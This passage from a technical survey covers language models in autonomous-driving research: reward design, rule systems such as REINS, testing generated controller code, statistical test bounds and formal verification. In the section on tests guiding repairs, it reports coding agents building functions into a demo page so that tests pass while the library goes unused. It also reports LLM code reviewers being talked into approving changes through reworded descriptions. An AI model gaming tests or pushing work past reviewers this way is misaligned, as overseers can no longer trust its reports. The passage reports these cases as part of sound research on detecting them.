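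The combined score sets a target speed. The software rescales it from the range −0.1 to 0.2 onto the range 0 to 1, then multiplies it by the maximum speed. If the combined score is −0.04 and the maximum is 30 km/h, the target is 0.2 × 30 = 6 km/h. The reward for speed is

1 − |actual speed − target speed| / maximum speed

so a car doing 24 km/h earns 0.4. The software multiplies this by similar factors for lane position, heading and steadiness. The network thus loses reward for approaching a pedestrian too fast, even if it never hits one. Actual collisions bring a large penalty. After training, the developers discard the detector and both vision-language models, leaving a small policy network.

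Huang and colleagues trained networks with different rewards in one CARLA town full of cars, pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. They tested each on ten new routes in the same town and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Reward | Routes completed | Collisions per route | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written: speed, lane position, collisions (Chen-SAC) | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 km/h |
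| Hand-written: smooth driving (ChatScene-PPO) | 40% | 0.60 | 6.1 km/h |
| Code written by a language model (Revolve) | 40% | 0.60 | 10.3 km/h |
| Description of danger only (LORD) | 0% | 0.07 | 1.5 km/h |
| Fixed good and bad descriptions (VLM-RL) | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 km/h |
| Fixed descriptions plus new ones (DriveVLM-RL) | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 km/h |

LORD achieved its low collision rate with a car that travelled only 4 metres on average. DriveVLM-RL beat the better hand-written reward by about two routes in thirty, a difference that could be due to chance. Revolve has a language model write reward code and improve it through an evolutionary search with human feedback. Huang and colleagues reused Revolve's best existing reward function, so the comparison does not show what a new search in this traffic would have produced.

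In four unfamiliar towns, DriveVLM-RL completed 5.8% of routes, compared with 6.8% for VLM-RL and 14.3% for the hand-written ChatScene-PPO reward. Its collisions were slower, averaging 4.9 km/h against about 11 km/h for the others. Training with the language model probably made the network slow down near danger, but the model's general knowledge did not help the network handle new road layouts. The network could learn only from its training scenes, which were all in one town. The simulator also gave it a perfect overhead map, which a real car would have to estimate.

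**A reward that no language model wrote.** Although Cui and colleagues describe Plan-R1 as learning from rewards shaped by a language model, its developers wrote the rewards by hand. What Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-R1*, borrowed from language models was the training recipe. They divided recorded movements into tokens and trained a network to predict the next one. Because more than 10% of the training scenes in nuPlan contained speeding, they then used reinforcement learning to correct habits the network had copied. The reward was

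R = (product of safety checks) × (weighted sum of comfort, speed-limit and progress scores)

Each safety check is 0 or 1, so a collision or a departure from the drivable area reduces the whole reward to zero.

A sensible reward formula can lose its emphasis on safety during training. The standard algorithm samples a group of trajectories for each scene, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose half the trajectories in a safe scene earn 0.79 and half earn 0.81, while in a dangerous scene half earn 0 and half earn 0.8. Every trajectory in both scenes then scores either +1 or −1, so a slight gain in comfort counts as much as avoiding a crash. Tang and colleagues divided by a fixed number instead, which in this example gives the dangerous scene 40 times the weight of the safe one. The same problem could affect a reward written by a language model, and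 an engineer would not find it by reading the formula.

### Rules from handbooks and from the model itself

Traffic law already exists as text, so another approach is to have a language model extract rules from it. A system called LLaDA interprets local driver handbooks, while DriReg retrieves relevant regulations and uses a language model to judge whether an action is legal. But handbooks often leave distances and times to the driver's judgement.

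Cui and colleagues rebuilt LLaDA and DriReg for the simulator they used to test REINS. On a crowded motorway, LLaDA collided in 35.5% of runs and DriReg in 21.8%. When they regenerated DriReg's rules with REINS's variables and set the thresholds from driving data, its collision rate fell to 18.9%, so precise thresholds helped only somewhat. Cui and colleagues also developed REINS, a competing system, so their versions may not represent the originals at their best.

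REINS, published in November 2026, draws its rules from the language model's general knowledge. It combines offline preparation with model calls during driving:

1. GPT-4o receives a list of 44 variables, such as headway, speed and road friction, and proposes which ones influence which. A statistical fit to driving data keeps the strongest links. Small neural networks then learn to predict how the variables change, forming a dynamics model.
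2. For each link, GPT-4o writes a rule with conditions, a confidence value and one of five meta-actions: change lane left, change lane right, go faster, go slower or carry on. It leaves the numerical thresholds open.
3. Software sets the thresholds from the data, for example at 1.5 standard deviations below the average. If the average distance to the car ahead is 45 metres and the standard deviation 14, "too close" means less than 24 metres.
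4. A database stores the rules, indexed by the variables that trigger them.
5. While the car drives, the planner looks up at most ten relevant rules, and a small network scores them. Two rules that favour "slower" with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
6. The dynamics model predicts the next second for the highest-scoring actions. The planner compares the predictions for safety, progress and comfort and selects an action.
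7. If no rule fits, or all the scores are low, GPT-4o proposes a new rule. The dynamics model predicts its effect, and the database stores the rule only if its conditions hold throughout the prediction.

Cui and colleagues tested REINS in four simulated settings and in replays of traffic recorded on German motorways and roundabouts. REINS took 1.9 to 4.6 milliseconds per decision and followed its own rules in more than 98% of steps. It had roughly 50% fewer collisions than the best of the other methods, a version of Plan-R1 adapted to the same tests.

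Collisions were still frequent on the simulated motorway, occurring in 5.7% of the 20-second runs, or about once every six minutes of driving. Cui and colleagues deliberately made the traffic difficult, and they say such rates are too high for deployment.

The 1.9 to 4.6 milliseconds exclude calls to GPT-4o, because the simulation paused while the model wrote a rule. Obtaining a usable rule took 1.59 seconds on average. Even in the last quarter of the motorway test, 12.8% of steps required a call. At five decisions a second, that is one call every 1.6 seconds, so in a moving car the model would be running almost all the time. Cui and colleagues propose running the calls in the background while the car takes a cautious fallback action, but the reported collision rates come from tests in which the simulation paused for every new rule.

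Their comparison with other methods has a similar problem. It lists 5.9 milliseconds per decision for DriveSpeak, which queries GPT-4o at every step, but that figure cannot include the time GPT-4o takes to answer.

The version more relevant to purely offline use has a fixed set of 88 motorway rules and makes no further model calls. It collided in 9.6% of runs, 25% fewer than Plan-R1.

The check uses a learned dynamics model, which is least reliable in unusual scenes, and these are also the scenes most likely to need a new rule. The model predicts only one second ahead, which is too short to reveal the danger in the earlier example of a car approaching quickly in the left lane.

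The published acceptance test also looks wrong for some rules. For example, a rule might tell the car to slow down when the time to collision is below 2 seconds. If slowing down works, the time to collision rises above 2 seconds, the rule's condition no longer holds, and the test rejects the rule. A better test would check separate safety conditions. REINS scores the predicted safety of each action before taking it, but treats danger as a penalty that enough progress could outweigh.

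The short menu of actions limits the planner too. One sample rule calls for emergency braking, but the closest available action is "slower".

**Rules added after release.** During the motorway test, the database grew from 88 rules to 145. If this happened in customers' cars, the software would differ from the version that was approved, and cars with different histories could respond differently to the same scene. An audit conducted after the new rules were already in use found that 54 of the 57 were consistent with driving guidelines and three were too specific. A carmaker could instead collect proposed rules from its cars, test them centrally and release those that pass in an update.

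### Cost, inspection and unforeseen scenes

| Approach | Large-model calls while driving | What engineers can inspect | Response to an unforeseen scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | None | The labels, but not how the network uses them | The network still outputs an action, which may be wrong |
| Distillation | None | Mainly the student's behaviour; the teacher's signals are unlabelled numbers | As above |
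| Language-shaped rewards | None | The goals, descriptions or reward code | As above |
| Fixed rules | None | Every rule and threshold | A default action, or a rule that fits badly |
| Rules that grow (REINS) | One whenever no rule fits well | The rules, but not the reasoning of the networks that score them and predict their effects | A model call, with a fallback action in the meantime |

With fixed rules, engineers can at least have the software record every scene that no rule covers, whereas a neural network needs a separate detector to flag unfamiliar scenes.

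Calling the model does not guarantee a better response. If timber falls from a lorry, REINS may represent it as a stationary vehicle ahead. An existing time-to-collision rule would then apply, so the planner would not call GPT-4o. Even if it did call GPT-4o, the model would receive no image, and the 44 variables, like ADRD's inputs, include nothing about an unstable load.

DriveVLM-RL has a similar blind spot during training. Its detector can request a description for an elephant or a giraffe, but not for timber.

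REINS also showed that offline rules depend heavily on the data used to prepare them. Cui and colleagues compiled rules from the German recordings and used them on the simulated motorway. At first, 86% of steps required a model call. When the system could not add new rules, 11.2% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 6.2% when it could.

### A small policy without a language model

Driving policies may not need a language model, even during training. In November 2026, the research group KE:SAI released a driving policy with 68 million parameters that finished ahead of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator. Guo and Su list the Alpamayo models at 10 billion parameters, about 150 times as many. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), training took less than a day on eight graphics processors and used about 1,800 hours of public driving data. Alpamayo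 1 had 80,000 hours of selected private data.

The policy receives the current front-camera image, another from one second earlier and the car's speed. It can also use points along the intended route. KE:SAI introduced these inputs in stages to keep the network from relying on shortcuts. The network first learned to recognise roads and objects from images, then to plan with the car's speed, and finally with route points. In the last stage, the developers removed each of the three points 91% of the time, so about 75% of examples had none (0.91³ ≈ 0.75).

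These stages address the same kind of failure as LangProp's rule that a stationary car should stay stationary. A network can predict most recorded driving by assuming the car will keep its current speed, but it will then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. Careful training reduced this problem without using explanations in words.

The result is good evidence that a policy can drive competitively in AlpaSim without a language model on board or as a teacher. It also weakens the case for distillation, because the small network outperformed a large driving model without copying it. The policy performed competitively on five other benchmarks with the same weights, so it was not specialised for one simulator.

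This comparison does not show that language is useless for driving. The two systems also differed in their data, architecture and training. The small policy's data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes, which may have helped it adapt to the simulator's images. An average driving score can also hide poor performance in rare scenes, where the case for language is strongest. Guo and Su cite an argument that lane-following and simple collision checks are enough to solve most of a widely used nuPlan test.

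A fairer test would train two copies of the same small network on the same recordings, one with labels from a language model and one without. Both would then drive through rare scenes absent from training, such as a lorry shedding its load. DRIFT came closest to this comparison, and its language training raised the overall driving score by only half a point.

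## Testing and reviewing generated driving code

Generated code has to pass the same checks as handwritten code. The checks that need the least time and equipment usually run first, so they catch errors such as a missing bracket before the code reaches a test track.

| Stage | What runs | Faults it can reveal | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling and linting | Nothing; software reads the code | Syntax errors, wrong types, forbidden constructs | A valid formula with the wrong sign |
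| Unit tests | One function, with chosen inputs | Wrong outputs, crashes on unusual inputs | Errors in how functions work together |
| Software-in-the-loop simulation | The program, in a simulated car and traffic | Late braking, choosing the wrong lane | Effects of the real computer and sensors |
| Hardware-in-the-loop simulation | The program on the car's own computer, connected to a simulated car | Missed deadlines, lack of memory, lost sensor messages | Errors in the simulated car and traffic |
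| Test track | The whole car | Differences in real steering, braking and tyre grip | Rare traffic situations |
| Supervised road driving | The whole car, with a safety driver | Situations nobody thought to test | Faults too rare to appear in the distance driven |

A linter searches code for suspicious or forbidden patterns. For cars, many of these patterns come from MISRA, a set of rules for safer C and C++. At the hardware stage, engineers can also run tests in which they add faults on purpose. *FaultGene* (2026) uses a language model to generate such tests for driving software.

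This short invented function shows how faults get through the early stages:

```python
def must_brake(me, cars):
    lead = cars[0]
    gap = lead.position - me.position               # m
    time_left = gap / (me.speed - lead.speed)       # s
    return time_left < 2
```

The syntax is valid, but the function has four faults:

- It assumes that the first car in the list is the one ahead, though that car may be behind or in another lane.
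- If there are no other cars, the list is empty and the program stops with an error.
- If both cars have the same speed, for example when they are standing in a queue, it divides by zero.
- If the car ahead is faster, the sign is wrong. With a gap of 30 metres and speeds of 25 and 27 m/s, the result is −15 seconds. That is less than 2, so the car brakes for a vehicle that is pulling away.

Four unit tests would expose all of them, whereas a simulation would do so only if its traffic happened to include these situations. The result can also depend on the programming language. Python stops with an error when it divides by zero, but C++ normally returns infinity, and the function would then correctly decide not to brake. Several of the studies below generated Python, while production cars mostly run C or C++, so engineers would have to test the program again after translating it.

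### The Volvo Cars and Chalmers experiments

*On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) describes an industrial trial of the generate-and-refine loop by researchers at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology. GPT-4 wrote a Python controller from a description of what the controller should do. The open-source traffic simulator esmini ran the controller in seven scenarios, and a script turned the logs into a plain-language report. One report described the car hitting the overtaking vehicle at 33.33 m/s after 13.3 seconds. GPT-4 then had one chance to correct the code. A full round took less than three minutes.

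The hardest function was an evasive lane change for situations where braking cannot prevent a collision. The researchers kept the car's speed constant, so it could escape only by steering. In three scenarios, at 40, 80 and 120 km/h, another vehicle cut in and braked when it was 0.4 seconds ahead, or about 13 metres at the highest speed. A United Nations regulation assumes that even a skilled driver needs 0.75 seconds to react. In two more scenarios, a third vehicle blocked the left lane. The last two scenarios contained no danger, so any lane change counted as a failure.

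In 20 attempts, GPT-4 wrote one program that passed all seven scenarios immediately and one that passed them all after correction. Six corrections introduced errors that stopped the program in some or all scenarios. Of the 14 corrected programs that still ran, five passed more scenarios than before. The average improvement was 37% for those five but only 9.2% for all 14, so the other nine must have got worse on average. The software discarded corrections that made a program worse.

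Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead, was easier. GPT-4 succeeded in 6 of 20 first attempts and 5 of 14 attempts at correction. The similar success rates give little reason to prefer correcting a program over starting again.

The programs were corrected and judged on the same seven scenarios, which the correction prompt described. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the two successful evasion programs would handle a new scenario.

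A companion study, *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025), kept the scenarios out of the prompts and allowed no corrections. It compared GPT-4 with five open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on four tasks, with 20 attempts per model and task.

| Task | GPT-4 successes out of 20 | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Brake above a set speed | 20 | 17 |
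| Move right if another vehicle is in the lane | 18 | 2 at most |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3 |
| Evasive lane change | 1 | 0 |

Success on an easy task did not reliably predict success on harder ones. DeepSeek-r1 wrote the 17 correct braking programs but no correct programs for any other task.

The researchers also recorded how the programs failed. Most models wrote code that divided by zero when two vehicles had the same speed, and CodeGemma's code often treated the first vehicle in the list as the one ahead. Some programs requested the same lane change twice, which moved the car two lanes and off the road. Two programs from the model Mistral put the car into reverse instead of braking. Some of GPT-4's programs had sound logic but a badly chosen threshold, so they changed lanes too late.

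People also make these mistakes. The published description of the braking task gives the speed limit as 10 m/s², which is an acceleration. LangProp's hand-written specification contained a similar mistake.

### Cruise control and emergency braking in Munich

In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) of the Technical University of Munich added more checks before the simulator. Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote adaptive cruise control in C++. Each version had to have the right structure, compile, pass a linter that applied MISRA rules, and pass unit tests. If a version failed any check, the model tried again.

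Getting the generated code through all four checks took an average of 16.3 iterations over three independent runs. The structure and compilation checks took about 2 each, the linter 4.3 and the unit tests 8. About half the iterations therefore went into fixing faults that appeared only when the code ran.

The three finished programs then drove in CARLA, using distances from a simulated depth camera and an object-detection network. This was a harder test than LangProp's, in which the programs received exact positions. All three stayed roughly 10 metres behind the vehicle ahead and kept their braking below the limit of 5 m/s².

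A fixed gap of 10 metres is suitable only at low speeds, because the standard behind the study requires a gap that grows with speed. If the minimum gap were 0.8 seconds, 10 metres would be enough only up to 12.5 m/s, or 45 km/h.

In *Automating Automotive Software Development*, Pan, Song and colleagues, another Munich group, used language models to generate an emergency braking system. They asked the models for both the functions and a description of how the components connect. GPT-4o produced a working system in three of five runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in two and Llama 3.3 in none. Gemini's functions were correct every time, but its descriptions of the connections were often wrong, which unit tests alone would have missed.

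The only driving test was to stop behind a stationary car at a red light. The written requirements were partial braking when the time to collision fell below 2 seconds and full braking below 1 second. Suppose that a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 100 km/h, and that partial and full braking mean 4 and 8 m/s². A program that follows the requirements starts braking 56 metres away, switches to full braking at about 23 metres and still hits the vehicle at roughly 44 km/h.

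Tests that only compare the code with those requirements would all pass. Finding the error requires a test based on the system's purpose, such as "do not hit a stationary car at any permitted speed".

### Evidence from newer coding agents

The models in these studies are old, and no published study appears to have repeated the Volvo experiments with a current coding agent. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns firmware, the software that runs on small controllers inside machines. Firmware presents some of the same difficulties as driving code because it must respond to sensors on time.

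*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 598 firmware tasks. When the agents could use only a compiler, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed hidden tests on simulated hardware. One program was meant to switch a light sensor between visible and ultraviolet light but set the wrong control bit. The ultraviolet reading was always zero, which is normal indoors, so the agent found the error only once it could simulate ultraviolet light.

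Agents that could change the inputs and inspect the hardware passed 89.1% of the tasks. When agents had only the compiler and the program's printed output, they did just 0.9 percentage points better than with the compiler alone, because they broke almost as many working programs as they repaired. An agent that develops a driving program in calm traffic could be misled in the same way, since a faulty emergency brake and a correct one both do nothing in those conditions.

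Agents can also write tests that are too weak. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) set five control tasks and graded the results with hidden tests. In the simplest task, a pump must start when a tank's level is below 30 and stop when it is above 80. Between those levels the pump must stay in its current state, and it must stop if the sensor sends no reading for more than a second. If an agent tests only levels of 20 and 90, its tests can pass without checking the last two rules.

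When agents had to rely on their own tests, GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate is wide, from 70% to 99%. GPT-5.4 ran its tests an average of 2.6 times per attempt, while Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, ran its tests more than 38 times per attempt and passed 2 of 15 runs.

Given these results, a current agent would probably do much better than GPT-4 on the Volvo tasks. But a program that compiles and passes its author's tests can still be wrong, and a failure rate of even a few per cent would be far too high for a car.

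### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a program fails in a fraction p of all scenarios, and engineers test it in N scenarios chosen independently and at random. The probability that it passes every one is (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, or one failure in about 330 scenarios. This estimate uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of failure-free runs. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A single failure in the 1,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

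The approximation is too rough for seven scenarios, but the exact equation gives a bound of 35%, so a program that passes seven random scenarios could still fail in about a third of all scenarios. The bound doesn't strictly apply to the Volvo programs, because the researchers chose the scenarios by hand and used them to correct the programs.

The runs must also be independent. A thousand copies of one cut-in, each starting a few centimetres further along the road, provide little more evidence than one. The program must stay the same throughout. If engineers correct it after run 900, they have to restart the count unless they can show that the change doesn't affect the earlier results.

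In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same calculation to real roads, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse than that, a fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years, longer than most software versions stay in use.

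Simulation can reduce the distance by skipping the uneventful miles. The calculation then has two parts for each type of scene:

failures per mile = sum of (encounters per mile × probability of failure in an encounter)

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs once every 10,000 miles. A car would have to drive 10 million miles to meet 1,000 of them, while a simulator can run 1,000 varied cut-ins quickly. If the program passes them all, its failure rate in cut-ins is at most 0.3%, so cut-ins cause at most one failure per 3.3 million miles.

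The accuracy of this result depends on the estimate of how often cut-ins happen and on how realistic the simulated drivers, sensors and brakes are. The list of scene types must also be complete. If nobody thinks of timber falling from a lorry, the sum omits its contribution. Engineers therefore typically test in simulation first and then repeat selected scenarios in the real world, as *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026) describes.

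Those repeats measure how far the simulator can be trusted. Zhao and colleagues compared their simulated hardware with physical boards and found that the two agreed on 98.3% of the sampled programs. That is a good result for developing firmware, but if a driving simulator gave the wrong result in 1.7% of scenarios, 1,000 simulated runs without a failure could not show that the real failure rate was below 0.3%.

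### When the tests guide the repairs

A test is good evidence about untested situations only if nobody has shaped the program to pass it. Suppose an evasion program changes lane too late at 80 km/h. A model that is told about this failure might correct how the program calculates the time to collision, or it might add a special rule for speeds between 75 and 85 km/h. Both versions pass the test, but the second still changes lane too late at 100 km/h. After many rounds of repair, a perfect score may mean only that the program has no faults left that these tests can detect.

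Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, observed an extreme form of this in web software. They asked agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rewrite a data table as a library of reusable components. The 222 tests operated a small demonstration page. In 12 runs the agents could run the tests while they worked, but not read the test code. In six others they had no access to the tests.

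Without access to the tests, the programs passed 148 to 189 of them. With access, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222, and the agent in the remaining run never used the tests. But in seven of the 12 runs, the agent built at least one major function directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing. The researchers confirmed this by disabling the unused library functions, which left the scores unchanged.

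Engineers could check a driving program's tests by disabling its emergency stop and running them again. If every test still passes, the tests provide no evidence that the emergency stop works.

Linter scores can also be misleading. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested a coding assistant at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. A simple pattern checker found 1.2 to 1.8 coding violations per generated C function, compared with 2.45 in the company's own production code. The generated functions scored better largely because they checked every input again, even where another part of the program already guaranteed that it was valid. These extra checks do not necessarily make the code safer, and they take up memory and make its timing harder to analyse.

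A final test in scenarios held back from the repairs, the last step of the generate-and-refine loop, is a better solution than hiding all test results from the model. The agents without access in the web experiment delivered incomplete programs, and detailed feedback also helped in Guo and colleagues' lunar-lander experiments. If the program fails the final test and goes back for repair, those scenarios then guide the repairs too, so the next final test needs new ones.

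Randomising the test scenarios makes a special rule for any one of them less useful. Kirchner and Knoll randomised the behaviour of the vehicle ahead and withheld the details of failed unit tests from the model. The variation also needs to cover the physical conditions that matter. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a neural controller that seemed highly reliable under its training conditions, typically one road surface and one starting state. Only 16.9% of 1,152 CARLA trials designed independently of the training were acceptable, meaning that the controller completed the manoeuvre and handed back the car in a recoverable state. Generated code with fixed thresholds could be just as sensitive to a wet road.

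**Adversarial search** deliberately looks for failures. In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), one language model writes traffic scenarios intended to cause a collision. When it stops finding new ones, a second, stronger model revises the first model's approach. This can find failures in hours that random traffic might not produce in years. But the share of these scenarios that end in a crash is not a failure rate for normal driving, because the search selects them for being dangerous. Some crashes may also be unavoidable for any driver, so engineers have to rule this out before they treat a crash as a fault.

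**Independent tests** guard against the same mistake appearing in both the code and its tests. If a model misunderstands "time gap" as a distance, it may write the wrong function and a test that confirms it. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family can miss the same defect, and they let developers run the checks themselves instead of leaving that decision to the agent. *SimuVerity* (2026), a benchmark for engineering models, has domain experts turn the requirements into tests. The tests cover normal operation, boundary values, combinations of faults, and the timing of a fault and the recovery from it. For a driving program, an expert might have the radar fail halfway through a lane change. Independent tests still don't help if the requirement is wrong, as in the emergency braking example.

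### What human reviewers can find

A reviewer can notice problems that no test covers. Someone reading the invented braking function can see within a minute that nobody considered an empty road. A reviewer can also ask whether a requirement makes sense, whether a threshold has a source, and whether the code does anything that nobody requested. An engineer who checks units could find the faulty stopping-distance formula in LangProp's published program.

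Researchers disagree about whether generated code is harder to review. Nouri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which programmers often failed to understand generated code or judge its correctness. They also interviewed 11 experts at two carmakers. Three who had reviewed generated code said it was easy to understand, and one found it easier than code written by people. All 11 rated the Volvo tool useful or very useful after watching a demonstration, but they wanted people to review and test any code meant for production.

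The amount of code is a more serious problem. The Volvo system could produce 40 versions of a controller in under an hour. If each had 100 lines and a reviewer read 200 lines an hour, reading them all would take 20 hours, and nearly all the versions would be useless. The companion study therefore proposes using simulation to eliminate the failures first, then having engineers review only the best candidates.

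Filtering out programs that fail their tests saves time but makes reviewing harder, because obvious faults become rare and the remaining ones are subtle. A reviewer who has approved 50 good programs in a row may also read the next one less carefully, a tendency called automation bias. To counter it, Nouri and colleagues suggest mixing known failures into the review and checking whether the engineers reject them.

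Planting faults also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers find 16 of 20 planted faults, or 80%, along with 8 real ones. If the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, there were probably about 10 real faults, and 2 remain. Real faults that passed every test may well be harder to spot, in which case more than 2 remain.

A language model can help review the code, but its judgement is easy to influence. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite experiments by Mitropoulos and colleagues (2026) in which the description attached to a code change swayed automated security reviews. An attacker who could keep rewording the description eventually got the change past the reviewer in every case tested. A coding agent that resubmits its work until an automated reviewer accepts it could have a similar effect, even if nobody intends it.

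In the AUMOVIO trial, nine developers used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. One said its code always followed the company's rules, and five said it did most of the time. The developers also ran the checking tool on code written by people. The trial was too small to show whether the assistant reduced the number of faults, and the researchers did not record how much of the generated code the developers kept or how heavily they edited it.

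## Proving properties of generated control code

A test checks a program on one input, while a mathematical proof covers every input that meets its assumptions. The difference matters even for a rule of one line. Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a safe following distance, and it writes "keep a gap of 2 seconds":

gap = 2v

where v is the car's speed in m/s. To judge this rule, the engineer needs an exact definition of a safe gap. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) provides one as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules. Under RSS, a car must be able to stop behind the car ahead even if that car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The minimum gap is

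d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

The formula describes the worst case. During the reaction time ρ, the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate a, and the first two terms give the distance it covers. It then brakes at b, the weakest braking it guarantees, which adds the third term. The last term is the distance the front car covers while braking from its speed w at its maximum rate B. If d is negative, no gap is necessary.

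When both cars travel at speed v, the formula reduces to d = v²/16 + 0.75v + 0.375. This assumes that the rear car has a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

| Speed | Gap under the 2-second rule | Gap that RSS requires | Long enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 10 m | 5.7 m | Yes |
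| 10 m/s | 20 m | 14.1 m | Yes |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 25.7 m | Yes |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 40.4 m | No |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 79.1 m | No |

Testing the rule at 5, 10 and 15 m/s would reveal no fault, and neither would a thousand more tests between those speeds. A solver instead searches for any speed at which 2v is less than d. This condition simplifies to v² − 20v + 6 > 0, which is true above about 19.7 m/s (71 km/h) and below about 0.3 m/s. At 30 m/s, in the worst case, the rear car would hit the stopped leader at about 45 km/h. At a standstill, the rule allows a gap of zero, although the car could still move 0.375 metres forward before it stopped.

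A 3-second gap is still too short above 35.8 m/s and below 0.2 m/s. But a gap of 3v + 1 metres is long enough at every speed v from 0 to 36 m/s (130 km/h), with at least 0.6 metres to spare.

This proves that the new rule always meets the RSS distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) separately gives a formal proof that this distance prevents collisions between two cars whose positions and speeds change continuously. That proof depends on what the rear car does as well as on the gap. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that an RSS rule pairs a safety condition with a "proper response", here braking, which the car must begin as soon as the condition fails.

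Real control programs have branches, memory and many inputs, so engineers use several methods to prove things about them.

| Method | What the software does | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Calculates the possible range of each variable without running the program | The ranges of the inputs |
| SMT solving | Searches for an input that breaks a rule | The translation of the program into formulas |
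| Model checking | Explores every sequence of events in a simplified world | That the simplified world leaves out nothing important |
| Deductive proof | Derives what each function promises from what it may assume | That the promises describe the intended behaviour |
| Reachability analysis | Calculates a set that contains every state the car could get into | The equations of motion and the error ranges |
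| Symbolic control | Builds a controller that solves a written problem | The equations of motion and the written problem |

### Ranges and solvers

The hypothetical braking function in the discussion of testing divided the gap by the difference between two speeds. If each speed can be anything from 0 to 40 m/s, static analysis calculates that the difference lies between −40 and 40 m/s. This range includes zero, so the software reports a possible division by zero, even if nobody thought to test the function in stationary traffic.

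Simple range analysis treats variables as unrelated, which produces false warnings. If two cars can each be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 metres along a road, the analysis calculates a gap of −1,000 to 1,000 metres, even if earlier code ensures that one car is ahead.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can take such relationships into account. Software translates each line of the program into an equation and each "if" into a choice between two formulas, then adds the opposite of the rule being checked. Any values that satisfy all of these at once are a counterexample, and if the solver shows that no such values exist, the rule holds for all permitted inputs. Many translations use exact numbers where the car's computer rounds, so a rule that holds by a tiny margin in the proof can fail in the car.

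Programs that remember earlier inputs are harder to check. Bounded model checking copies the program's steps a fixed number of times and passes the result to a solver. Suppose a warning should come on after ten low readings in a row. A check of the first five steps would never reach the warning, so it could not find a fault in it. A program that runs indefinitely also needs a proof by induction, which shows that each step preserves the required property.

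### Checking a controller against traffic rules

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) presented an early application to driving, a method called DPO-AF, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*. They asked the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for the steps of manoeuvres such as turning right at a traffic light. The model then rewrote the steps using a fixed list of observations and actions, and an algorithm converted them into a state machine with one state per step.

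The researchers also supplied a model of each junction, showing how the lights could change and when cars and pedestrians could appear. A model checker called NuSMV combined the junction with the controller and checked every possible sequence of events against 15 traffic rules. The rules were written in temporal logic, in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". One of them amounts to

□(turn right → no car from the left and no pedestrian on the right)

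The original controller checked for a car from the left, then for a pedestrian, and then turned. NuSMV found a sequence in which the light turned red and a car arrived from the left during the pedestrian check. The controller turned into the car's path because it didn't look left again. Yang and colleagues argue that a human inspector would be unlikely to notice this case.

The verification results were then used to train the model. Of two answers to the same request, the one that satisfied more rules became the preferred example, and training on about 3,000 such pairs raised the share of rules satisfied from 60% to over 90%. The improved right-turn controller checked for cars and pedestrians at the same time, immediately before turning.

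These controllers contain no distances, speeds or durations, so the proof covers only the order of decisions. In the model, the check and the turn happen in one step, but a real turn takes several seconds, and another car can arrive in that time. Adding detail would make the search larger. The ten yes-or-no observations that the paper lists already allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each additional observation would double that number.

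The rules can also be weaker than they look. One requires that if there is a pedestrian, the car eventually stops. It sets no deadline, so a car that drives past the pedestrian and stops at the next junction satisfies it.

### Proof from contracts

Deductive proof works on the program itself, one function at a time. Each function has a contract that states what it may assume (its precondition) and what it must deliver (its postcondition). For programs in C, engineers often write contracts in a language called ACSL. The improved following-distance rule would look like this:

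```c
/*@ requires 0 <= v <= 36;
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  \result >= v*v/16 + 0.75*v + 0.375; */
double min_gap(double v) { return 3*v + 1; }
```

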